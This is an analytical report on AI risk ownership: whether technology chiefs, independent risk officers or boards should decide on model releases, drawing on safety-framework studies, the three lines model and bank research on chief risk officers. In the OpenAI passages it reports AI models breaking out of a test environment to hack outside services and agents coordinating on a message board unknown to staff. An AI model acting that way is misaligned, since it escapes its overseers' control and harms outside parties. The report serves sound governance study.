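# Which executive should own AI risk, and what personal accountability regimes achieve

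## What it means to own a risk, and who owns AI risk now

A risk owner is the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable and answers for the result. Every company that builds or uses artificial intelligence has to choose which executive will own its AI risks. Custom has mostly settled which executive owns older risks, such as those from mortgage lending at a bank or maintenance at an airline, but there is no such custom for AI yet.

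Five candidates to own AI risk come up repeatedly. The first is the technology chief, whose teams build or deploy the AI and whose title may be chief technology officer, head of research or chief AI officer. The second is the risk officer, usually the chief risk officer, who sets limits and challenges decisions but does not run the business that takes the risk. The third, found at some AI developers, is a safety executive whose main job is the safety of the company's AI. The fourth is the chief executive together with the board. The fifth option is to make every executive responsible for AI risk in their own area, much as the UK Senior Managers Regime has made named bank executives answer to regulators for defined parts of the firm since 2016.

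### Four roles inside one word

In ordinary speech "responsible" covers four roles, and people discussing AI governance often switch between them. Somebody does the work, such as writing the code, running the tests or filling in the risk assessment. Somebody decides, with the authority to refuse as well as to approve. Somebody has to explain the decision to a person or body that can impose consequences, such as a board that can dismiss or a regulator that can fine. And somebody bears the loss if there is harm, which may be the shareholders, an insurer or, if nobody else does, the injured person.

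Accountability, strictly, means having to answer for a decision. Owning a risk means both making the decisions about it and answering for them, and separating the two causes a good deal of trouble. An executive who answers for someone else's choice can become a scapegoat, while one who never has to explain a decision can gamble with other people's safety. Paying a penalty is different from answering for a decision, because a company can pay a large fine out of its earnings without anyone inside it having to justify the choice that led to it. Doing the work does not make someone the owner of the risk, though junior staff sometimes get the blame after an accident.

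### The three lines model

Banks use the three lines model to separate the people who take a risk, those who set limits and challenge the risk-takers, and the internal auditors who check both groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors last revised the model in 2020.

When a bank considers a £20 million loan to a property company for an office block, the lending team is the first line. A relationship manager collects the borrower's accounts, commissions a valuation and proposes terms, and the head of commercial lending approves the loan. If the borrower defaults, the loss counts against that unit's results and, in a well-run bank, reduces the head's bonus.

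The second line is the risk function under the chief risk officer. Its staff set limits in advance, such as no loan above 65% of a building's value and no more than a tenth of the bank's lending in offices. They check the proposal against those limits and question the valuation. They can refuse a loan that breaks the limits or send it up to a committee. They earn nothing from the loan, so they have less reason than the lenders to convince themselves it is sound.

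Internal audit, the third line, checks a sample of loan files a year later to see whether the lenders kept within the limits and whether the risk staff really challenged them. It does not judge whether the office block loan is a good one. The auditors report to the board's audit committee, so neither the head of lending nor the chief risk officer can suppress the findings.

The head of commercial lending owns the risk here. The chief risk officer does not, despite the title. In practice the division is less clear, because many banks require a credit officer from the risk function to countersign loans above a certain size. An officer who has countersigned shares in the decision and will find it harder to criticise later.

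### A release decision

Suppose a company that develops AI models has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company must do when a model reaches them. One threshold concerns help with making biological weapons, and the company has defined it as a score of 60% on a set of laboratory-planning tasks. Below 60%, the company may release a model with its ordinary safeguards. At 60% or above, it must first add protections, which would take two months. Its new model scores 57%, the release date is nine days away, and a competitor has just released a strong model.

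In many companies, the evaluation team that tests a model will sit inside the research division that built it. The team's choices affect the result, because the testers decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how much effort goes into getting its best performance. The reported score reflects only the performance they managed to get. A model that scores 57% after a week of that effort might score 63% after a month.

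Somebody then has to interpret the 57% score. A margin of error of four points would put the threshold inside the range of plausible scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If the company wrote no margin into its framework, the interpreter has to invent one nine days before launch. This step is easy to overlook, but it may decide the outcome, since the executive who signs will probably see a one-page summary with "below threshold" at the top.

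The five candidates compete over who signs off, and published frameworks often leave that open. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. An outsider reading such a document could not tell whether the evaluation team can stop the release or only send a memo raising concerns.

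If the judgement is wrong, the harm will fall mostly on people who did not make it. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer of advanced models violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. There may be no violation in this case, because the score of 57 is below 60. If someone later uses the model to make a weapon, the victims bear the harm, and a court may or may not make the company compensate them for part of it. A bad loan will show up in the results of the bank's head of lending within a few years, but the damage from a bad release could fall on strangers, and people may never trace it to the score.

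### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

Most companies don't release AI models. A bank that buys a chatbot from a supplier worries about wrong advice to customers, leaked data, unfair refusals of credit, or a software update that breaks the system overnight. Departments across the bank make many small decisions about AI, so there is no single launch for anyone to approve. The natural candidates to own the risk are the head of the business line that uses the tool, the chief information officer, and a risk officer who already oversees the bank's statistical models. At a developer, they are the head of research, the safety executive and the chief executive.

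AI users have a further difficulty because someone else built the system and did most of the testing. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the two main British financial regulators, published their fourth survey on AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). An executive at such a firm can make a decision and answer for it while knowing very little of what ought to inform it.

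*An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, describes different views among regulators, firms and vendors on accountability and shared responsibility. Some companies both build and use AI. Microsoft, for example, develops models, sells them and uses them in its own offices, and the right person to own the risk may differ for each activity.

### Who owns AI risk at the developers

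The most detailed evidence for developers is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted these criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. For each company and criterion, the study gives a percentage score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

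One governance criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a comparable position, its Responsible Scaling Officer, in detail. Cohere, G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi) and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning an adjacent role without describing it in detail. Internal audit, the third line, also looks weak, since seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on its involvement.

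A score of 75% reflects the researchers' judgement of how fully a document met the criterion, not how much power the officer has on the day of a release. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not match practice. A company could have a powerful risk officer and leave the post out of its published framework.

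The criterion is also biased, at least for this report's purpose, because it treats one of the five candidates as the right owner. A developer whose framework explicitly gave every release decision to the chief executive, with a duty to explain it to the board, would have a clear risk owner and could still score 0% on this criterion. The result is therefore good evidence that few developers had written an independent risk officer into their frameworks by late 2025, but much weaker evidence that nobody owned the risk. The remark about unclear decision and veto rights bears more directly on whether anyone did, and is the more worrying finding.

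Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions of the documents without clear justification, so any score dates quickly. They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of any peer on every criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four headings. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from established precedents in other industries, whereas the analysis of AI risks may need methods that are still being developed. If they are right, a lack of know-how does not explain the shortage of named owners.

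### Who owns it everywhere else

Financial firms have more experience naming accountable people, and they do so more often, at least formally. The regulators' third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 84% had one or more people accountable for their AI framework, the most common of the sixteen governance measures surveyed.

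When asked who was accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI named executive leadership, 64% named developers and data science teams, and 57% named the business staff who use the system. Firms could give several answers, and most reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. This may be because different systems in one firm have different owners. But a firm that names its data scientists is probably using "accountable" to mean the people who do the work, and one that lists executives, developers and users together may have named everyone involved with the system without settling which of them can stop it.

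The UK Senior Managers Regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so each firm decides who answers for it. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that an FCA paper on AI in financial services, published in October 2026, found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

The 2026 survey found a similar pattern in practice. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire. Among those 105, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Writing a policy and naming its owner take little effort. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the firms that took part and cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years, because the respondents and the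 scope had changed. The answers are all self-reported, and firms that don't know who owns their AI may be less likely to complete a long questionnaire from their regulator.

Outside finance the numbers are rougher. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, draws on BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. In the survey, 31% of chief executives said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. The question combines three responsibilities, so a chief executive who approves the AI budget could honestly say yes without ever having refused a project on safety grounds. BSI does not report how many chief executives were in the sample or compare their answers with those of their colleagues, some of whom might have claimed the same responsibility.

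BSI sorts the arrangements it found into four types: a chief AI officer, a wider remit for an existing executive such as the chief information officer, a council or similar shared body, and ownership by individual business units. It found "little evidence that any single governance model consistently outperforms the others". BSI sells AI training and certification, so it has an interest in telling companies that they need more governance. This finding does little to serve that interest, which makes it more credible. Age seems to matter, since 41% of organisations less than five years old had a dedicated person or team for AI compliance, against 63% of more mature ones. That gap is a concern because many AI companies are young.

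The surveys record who holds a title at one moment. None of them follows companies over time to see whether those with one kind of owner had fewer accidents, or stopped more bad projects, than those with another. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because large, old and heavily regulated firms are more likely to appoint an owner and also differ from other firms in many ways.

HSBC named its first chief AI officer in March 2026, and Deloitte's British firm followed in June. According to BSI, companies typically create the post to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption, direct implementation, manage budgets and help staff adapt, a list that does not include risk.

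## The case for the technology or research chief

The executive who runs AI development usually knows more about a new model than any other executive, because the people who trained it, and in many companies those who tested it, report to that executive. The same executive allocates the computing power needed to train, test and serve models, and has a large say over the release date. Any other risk owner would depend on the technology chief to supply the facts and carry out the decision.

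Under standard risk doctrine, whoever takes a risk should own it, which is why the head of commercial lending, rather than the chief risk officer, owned the office block loan. The lender knows the borrower, and people who will answer for a loss take more care at the start because they can't leave the problem for another department to catch. A technology chief who owns the risk has to think about dangerous capabilities when choosing the training data, months before there is a finished model to test. An owner from outside development tends to get involved after the developers have made the expensive choices.

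The argument from knowledge applies to AI better than the argument from incentives. The harm from a bad release may fall on strangers, so a technology chief faces consequences only if the company or a regulator imposes them. Regulators sometimes do, as when a British regulator fined the former technology chief of the bank TSB over a failed computer migration.

This executive can also stop work quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models on research machines wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the paused work item by item to decide what could resume. Under procedures it has since adopted,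 a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Acting at that speed requires direct control of the machines. But the person with that control need not own the risk, because a company could give an independent officer the same control.

### Schuett's proposal and what came after

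*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sets out who in an AI company should hold each role in the three lines model. Earlier writers had mentioned the model in connection with AI, but Schuett found no concrete plan for putting it into practice.

Under the proposal, the person running the work is the first to be responsible for managing risk. At a research lab, that is the senior researcher in charge of a project. At a large technology company, it is the manager of an AI product, or of the AI part of a larger product. Middle managers come next, and the executive in charge of product development or research, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, is ultimately responsible. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between two or more executives, because that can dilute it.

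The chief risk officer remains "the single point of accountability for the risk management process". The technology chief answers for taking the risk, and the risk officer answers for whether the company has a working system for finding, measuring and reporting risks. The risk officer also reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so a warning can reach them even if the technology chief doesn't want to hear it. Internal audit remains the third line.

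Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although 75% of internal auditors in a 2015 survey covering 166 countries reported that their organisation followed it. Organisations may follow it out of habit. Its failure to prevent past scandals could mean that it doesn't work or that companies implemented it badly. The argument for using it at AI companies therefore rests on its plausibility and its long use elsewhere.

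Later proposals also assigned ownership of a risk and oversight of it to different people. In February 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the developers' safety frameworks, proposed that companies name an owner for each major risk and appoint a separate officer to advise and challenge those owners. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Its signatories agree that the executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, will own the resulting risks. The code makes the separation stricter by requiring at least one executive to support and monitor the risk work without also running research or product development.

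### The release decision with the research chief as owner

Suppose the research chief owns the decision on the model that scored 57% against a threshold of 60%, nine days before launch. More testing can start the same afternoon, because the research chief can assign the best evaluators and a block of computing power to it directly. An owner elsewhere in the company would have to request the testing, and the research division would weigh that request against its other work. Engineers can also start building the extra protections while testing continues, so that if a second round gives 61%, the company is already a week into the two months it needs to build them.

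The research chief can also make a better-informed decision. In a few conversations, they can go beyond the one-page summary and learn whether the testers ran out of time, whether they tested the version the company means to ship, and whether the model is still improving with further training. Those facts determine how reassuring a three-point gap should be.

The research chief is also the only executive who can check whether the team tried as hard to raise this score as it did to raise the scores in the launch announcement. The research chief knows how many people spent how many weeks getting the best coding results out of the model, and can compare that with the week they spent on the laboratory-planning tasks. A risk officer could ask about the difference but would have to trust the answer.

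OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European rules, addresses this uncertainty. In it, the company promises to treat a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. A research chief who followed this practice would read 57% as "at least 57%", add the protections and accept the delay.

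In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it slowed development (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the "critical" threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so it had been right to slow development before it had proof.

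The decision also held up major work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. But the pause came weeks after a public break-in, while reporters and members of Congress were asking questions, so it is weaker evidence of what a research chief would do without that pressure and with a competitor ahead. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision.

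The break-in also weakens the claim that builders know their systems best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Forlini adds that the company's AI agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

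An independent risk officer would probably have started from the same low estimate, because it was the only one available. But a rule that the company must monitor every model with access to tools requires no estimate. Someone outside research is more likely to insist on such a rule, since monitoring takes computing power away from research, about a fifth of what is used to run the monitored models. OpenAI has since adopted a version of this rule for its more capable models.

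### OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI placed safety more firmly under research as these events were unfolding. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) gives details from a staff memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended), who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

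Chen gave two reasons. The first was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The second, which repeats the doctrinal argument, was that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. If a safety team sees a model only at the end, it can approve or delay it, but a team that works with the researchers can change how they train it.

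Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen's first reason can also support the critics' side, since faster releases would increase the need for someone whose job doesn't depend on the pace. The critics also point out that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power, in May 2024. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

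The July change was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, an aggregator's summary of reporting by The Information, safety already reported to Chen by the spring. If so, OpenAI's July change combined research and safety one level further down, in a single executive's job, rather than ending an independent reporting line. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the company had cut safety procedures to ship faster, and suggested more charitably that a young industry is still working out where in the process safety checks belong.

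On paper, the change of reporting line did not change who approves a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework is no more specific about people. It assigns responsibility to an American and an Irish legal entity, and gives the Irish company's board oversight for European purposes. Glaese may have decisive influence in practice, but neither framework makes the vice president of research and safety the risk owner.

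The structure has continued to change. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety", no longer using the word "interim". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and notes that nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior staff by subject. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

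The Next Web gives arguments for and against a central team. Warnings may be filed there and forgotten, and the team may sit too far from the people who understand the models. But it can consider a model's risks together, and regulators and staff know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) lists further departures, including the head of ethics, the chief futurist, a former leader of safety teams and several commercial executives. One of its sources described the executive exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperformers, so the departures are poor evidence about safety in particular.

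David Robinson's resignation in October bears more directly on Chen's argument. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, covered in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the company's culture was the problem, not a missing rule. Chen had described the same pace and concluded that safety belonged inside research. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

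### Chief AI officers with two jobs

In organisations that use AI without building it, the technology chief may be a chief AI officer, and the reasons BSI lists for creating that post are mostly about promoting AI. The Biden administration required US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers who would both encourage the use of AI and manage its risks. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced those instructions with memorandum M-25-21, which kept the post, but the White House now presented the officers chiefly as advocates for AI.

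Chief AI officers still have rules to enforce. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and keep them under human oversight. An agency that can't comply has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

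Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool that flags claims as possible fraud, and it hasn't finished testing the tool by the deadline. The programme's managers ask for a waiver. The chief AI officer has spent a year urging those managers to adopt AI, and refusing would mean switching off one of the agency's most prominent tools. But the officer must justify a waiver in writing and report it to the budget office, so outsiders can notice if the agency grants waivers freely. Counting waivers would still miss part of the problem, because an agency can also avoid the required practices by deciding that a tool is not high-impact.

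There is still a decent argument for combining the jobs. Staff tend to avoid an official who can only say no, and they may start using AI tools without telling that official. An officer who also supplies approved tools and project money will hear more about how staff use AI. Whether the better information outweighs the more lenient judgement probably depends on how the agency's head measures the officer's success. If the measure is the number of systems in use, I would not expect the officer to keep policing them for long.

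### Can separate advisers fix the conflict of interest?

A technology chief who owns the risk of a release also wants the release, because he or she has promised a date and a delay would help a competitor. In the 57% case, the research chief can decide that one week of testing was enough. That judgement is technically defensible, but it is also convenient, and research on conflicts of interest in other fields suggests that people slant such judgements without noticing.

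Schuett, like most defenders of this view, would leave the decision with the technology chief and have people with no stake in the launch advise on it. Such advisers have often been weak. Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines model, including that risk staff are too close to the profit-makers, lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. The expertise gap is likely to be worse at an AI developer than at a bank, because few people outside the research division can judge whether an evaluation was thorough.

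OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should have the expertise, but its members are OpenAI leaders, and the executives they advise can reject their recommendations. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a process for disputes and terms for publication.

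Assessors of this kind don't have to rely on the research chief's summary, and they can tell outsiders what they found. But they have no vote on a launch, and the scheme is a pilot. Any adviser, internal or external, can offset the conflict only if overruling the advice has consequences for the technology chief. In the release case, that means the chief executive and the board receive the evaluators' argument for another month of testing, along with the research chief's reasons for refusing it, before the launch date.

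## The case for an independent risk officer

Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, require a large bank's chief risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which makes the officer hard for other executives to ignore. Schuett proposes the same two reporting lines for the risk officer at an AI company, while the chief technology officer would own the risk. The case for an independent risk officer depends on how much such an adviser can achieve without making the decisions.

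### Why the adviser should not decide

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail SaferAI's proposal for separate owners and advisers. A senior committee makes the large decisions under go/no-go rules the company writes in advance. The chief risk officer's central team tracks risks, questions the owners' reasoning and prepares information for the board.

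They want to keep owner and adviser apart because of conflicts of interest, such as the one a research chief faces over a launch. They expect deadlines and performance targets to take priority over safety when there is no independent challenger. They add that managers at every level have reason to pass good news upwards and leave out the bad, so the people at the top may see only a small part of what their staff know. A risk team with its own access to staff can get around some of that filtering.

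Under the rule Campos and colleagues propose, if a model reaches a danger threshold and the company can't put the matching protections in place, development has to wait until it can. The risk officer has no veto, so a great deal depends on who wrote the threshold and who decides that a model has reached it.

### Limits, tests, escalation and vetoes

The officer's first power is over limits. Campos and colleagues start from a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a size of harm. The company then translates it into two measurable thresholds, one for the model's capabilities and one for the strength of its protections. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of the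 three quantities determine the third, so a company that wants less risk at the same score needs stronger protections.

The authors would rather have regulators set the risk tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by requiring fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until regulators do, each company has to choose its own limit, and it would be natural for the risk officer to draft it and the board to approve it. The authors concede that tying a test score to a probability of harm is still difficult. An officer's limit would therefore rest partly on expert guesswork, but the experts would make their guesses before anyone knew the model's score. The authors recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken the limit.

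The officer's second power is to approve the testing protocol, which sets how often the company will test, how long the testers will have and which tools the model may use. Campos and colleagues want the tests to estimate the upper bound of a model's abilities, with testers trying as hard as a real attacker would. They also want outsiders to vet the protocol and run their own tests.

The third is escalation. Under the Dodd-Frank rules, the board's risk committee must have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. A quarterly meeting could come too late for a dispute nine days before a launch, so a risk officer at an AI developer would also need the right to call a meeting. The officer needs protection from dismissal too. A circular on bank governance from the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2017), requires a bank's governing body to appoint and remove the chief risk officer,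 which prevents a chief executive from dismissing the officer alone.

Some companies go further and let the officer block a decision. Banks commonly allow risk staff to refuse a loan that breaks an agreed limit, which fits the theory well enough because the officer is only applying a rule. But an officer with a general power to stop anything that seems too dangerous shares responsibility for every release, as a credit officer does for a loan they countersign. Such an officer may also become too cautious, because they would be blamed personally for a bad launch but would not share in the profits from a good one. A middle course is to let the officer's objection hold up a release until the chief executive or the board's committee overrules it in writing.

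### The release decision with an independent risk officer

The officer could have been most useful months before the model scored 57% against a threshold of 60%. The test had a margin of error of about four points, so the officer could have written into the framework that any score of 56% or more counts as reaching the threshold. The model would then have needed the extra protections, and nobody would have had to interpret its score nine days before launch.

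The two-month delay might also have been shorter. Campos and colleagues suggest predicting which thresholds a model will reach, based on the known relationship between computing power and ability. A forecast close to 60% would have been a reason to start building the protections during training.

But if the company wrote no margin into its framework, the officer can't treat 57 as exceeding 60. The officer can still check the testing against the approved protocol. If the protocol calls for the effort a determined attacker would make, one week of testing may fall short, and the officer can refuse to certify the result. The research chief might reply that another month of testing would change little, and that a competitor's model can probably do the same things already.

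The officer then sends both arguments to the board's risk committee and asks it to meet before the launch. The directors may know very little about evaluating models, and they may well side with the research chief, who understands the system much better than the officer does. But the research chief has had to explain in writing why one week was enough, which is harder than leaving the question out of a one-page summary.

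The main weakness of an independent risk officer is limited access to information. The evaluators work for the research chief, who influences their promotions, so the officer may never hear that they ran out of time to finish testing. Access to the test logs and a right to question the evaluators privately would help. Moving the evaluators onto the officer's staff would help more, but it would take them further from the people who trained the model, and OpenAI cited that distance as a reason for bringing safety closer to research.

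### What happened at banks with strong risk officers

AI developers have too little experience with risk officers for anyone to measure the results, but banks have decades of it. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It uses company filings from 1994 to 2009 to build an index of the strength of each bank's risk function. Four of the index's six components concern the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

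Tail risk here means the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, and its mean was 4.7%. In data for 1995 to 2010, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. A typical loss on those days would therefore shrink from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%, a useful but modest reduction. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

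The result is weaker evidence about the officer's role than the paper's title suggests. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. Only higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure alone had a statistically significant relationship with tail risk.

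Their paper also cites a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues that measured the damage more directly. It found that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on the loans they made.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the officer's reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected governance data for 372 American banks in 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008. Only 49 of the banks had a risk officer on the executive board. The researchers had details of reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly larger ones. Among these, banks whose officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

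This is the most useful finding for anyone designing the job, but it rests on 85 banks and one crisis. Most of the paper's other measures of risk governance, such as having a dedicated risk committee, showed no significant relationship with performance, and with that many measures, one or two might stand out by luck. The authors had predicted this result, though, reasoning that a chief executive pursuing growth and an officer trying to restrain it will often want different things.

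### Appointments that made no difference, or made things worse

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks' use of new and complex derivatives rose after they appointed chief risk officers. According to a University of Toronto account, the study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Those with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest types, such as credit derivatives and swaps traded privately between institutions, but no more likely to use older, safer types such as futures. The account also gives the example of JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The whole market was booming in those years, so the comparison across banks is much better evidence than JPMorgan's growth.

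The most careful test of whether a risk officer causes a change in risk comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which forced some banks to appoint one. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at large banks that already complied. For risk officers, the relevant group was the 23 banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Nineteen already had an officer, so the law forced only four to appoint one.

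Risk fell in both groups after the crisis, but it fell less at those four. The difference was equal to 23% of the median bank's share price volatility. This may be because risk had jumped more during the crisis at the 19 banks that already had officers, and so had further to fall, rather than because the new officers made their banks riskier. The difference was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The law also forced 14 banks to create a risk committee, and those banks became no safer than the 38 that already had one.

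The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reaches the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 versions of the test across officers and committees, using five measures of risk and data extended to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. There were still too few banks near the $50 billion line to compare those just above it with those just below, so the null result for committees is much firmer than the one for officers.

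Newer work also gives little support for simply appointing a chief risk officer. Afaneh's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Risk Governance*, studied 241 American banks from 2016 to 2019. Having a chief risk officer had no significant relationship with credit risk, regulatory risk or insolvency risk, and banks with one performed slightly worse financially. Credit risk was lower at banks whose officers had held the post longer, which could mean that officers improve with experience or that officers at safe banks keep their jobs.

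Well-known failures can support arguments for or against having a risk officer. JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion in a London trading scandal in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. The vacancy may have contributed to the collapse, or it may have been another sign of a badly run bank.

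### Cautious banks may choose strong officers

Banks with strong risk officers could be safer even if the officers never changed a decision. Directors who dislike risk may both lend carefully and hire a senior, well-paid risk officer. If their banks come through a crisis in good shape, a researcher will find that strong officers go with safe banks. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. They also describe a hedging channel, which has the opposite effect. Banks that plan to take large risks may hire strong officers because they need them, and this would make good officers look useless or harmful.

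One study used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test whether banks adjust their controls to their risks. If they do, the banks that lost most in 1998 should have strengthened their risk functions most afterwards. Instead, banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, which suggests that caution and strong controls both come from a bank's lasting character.

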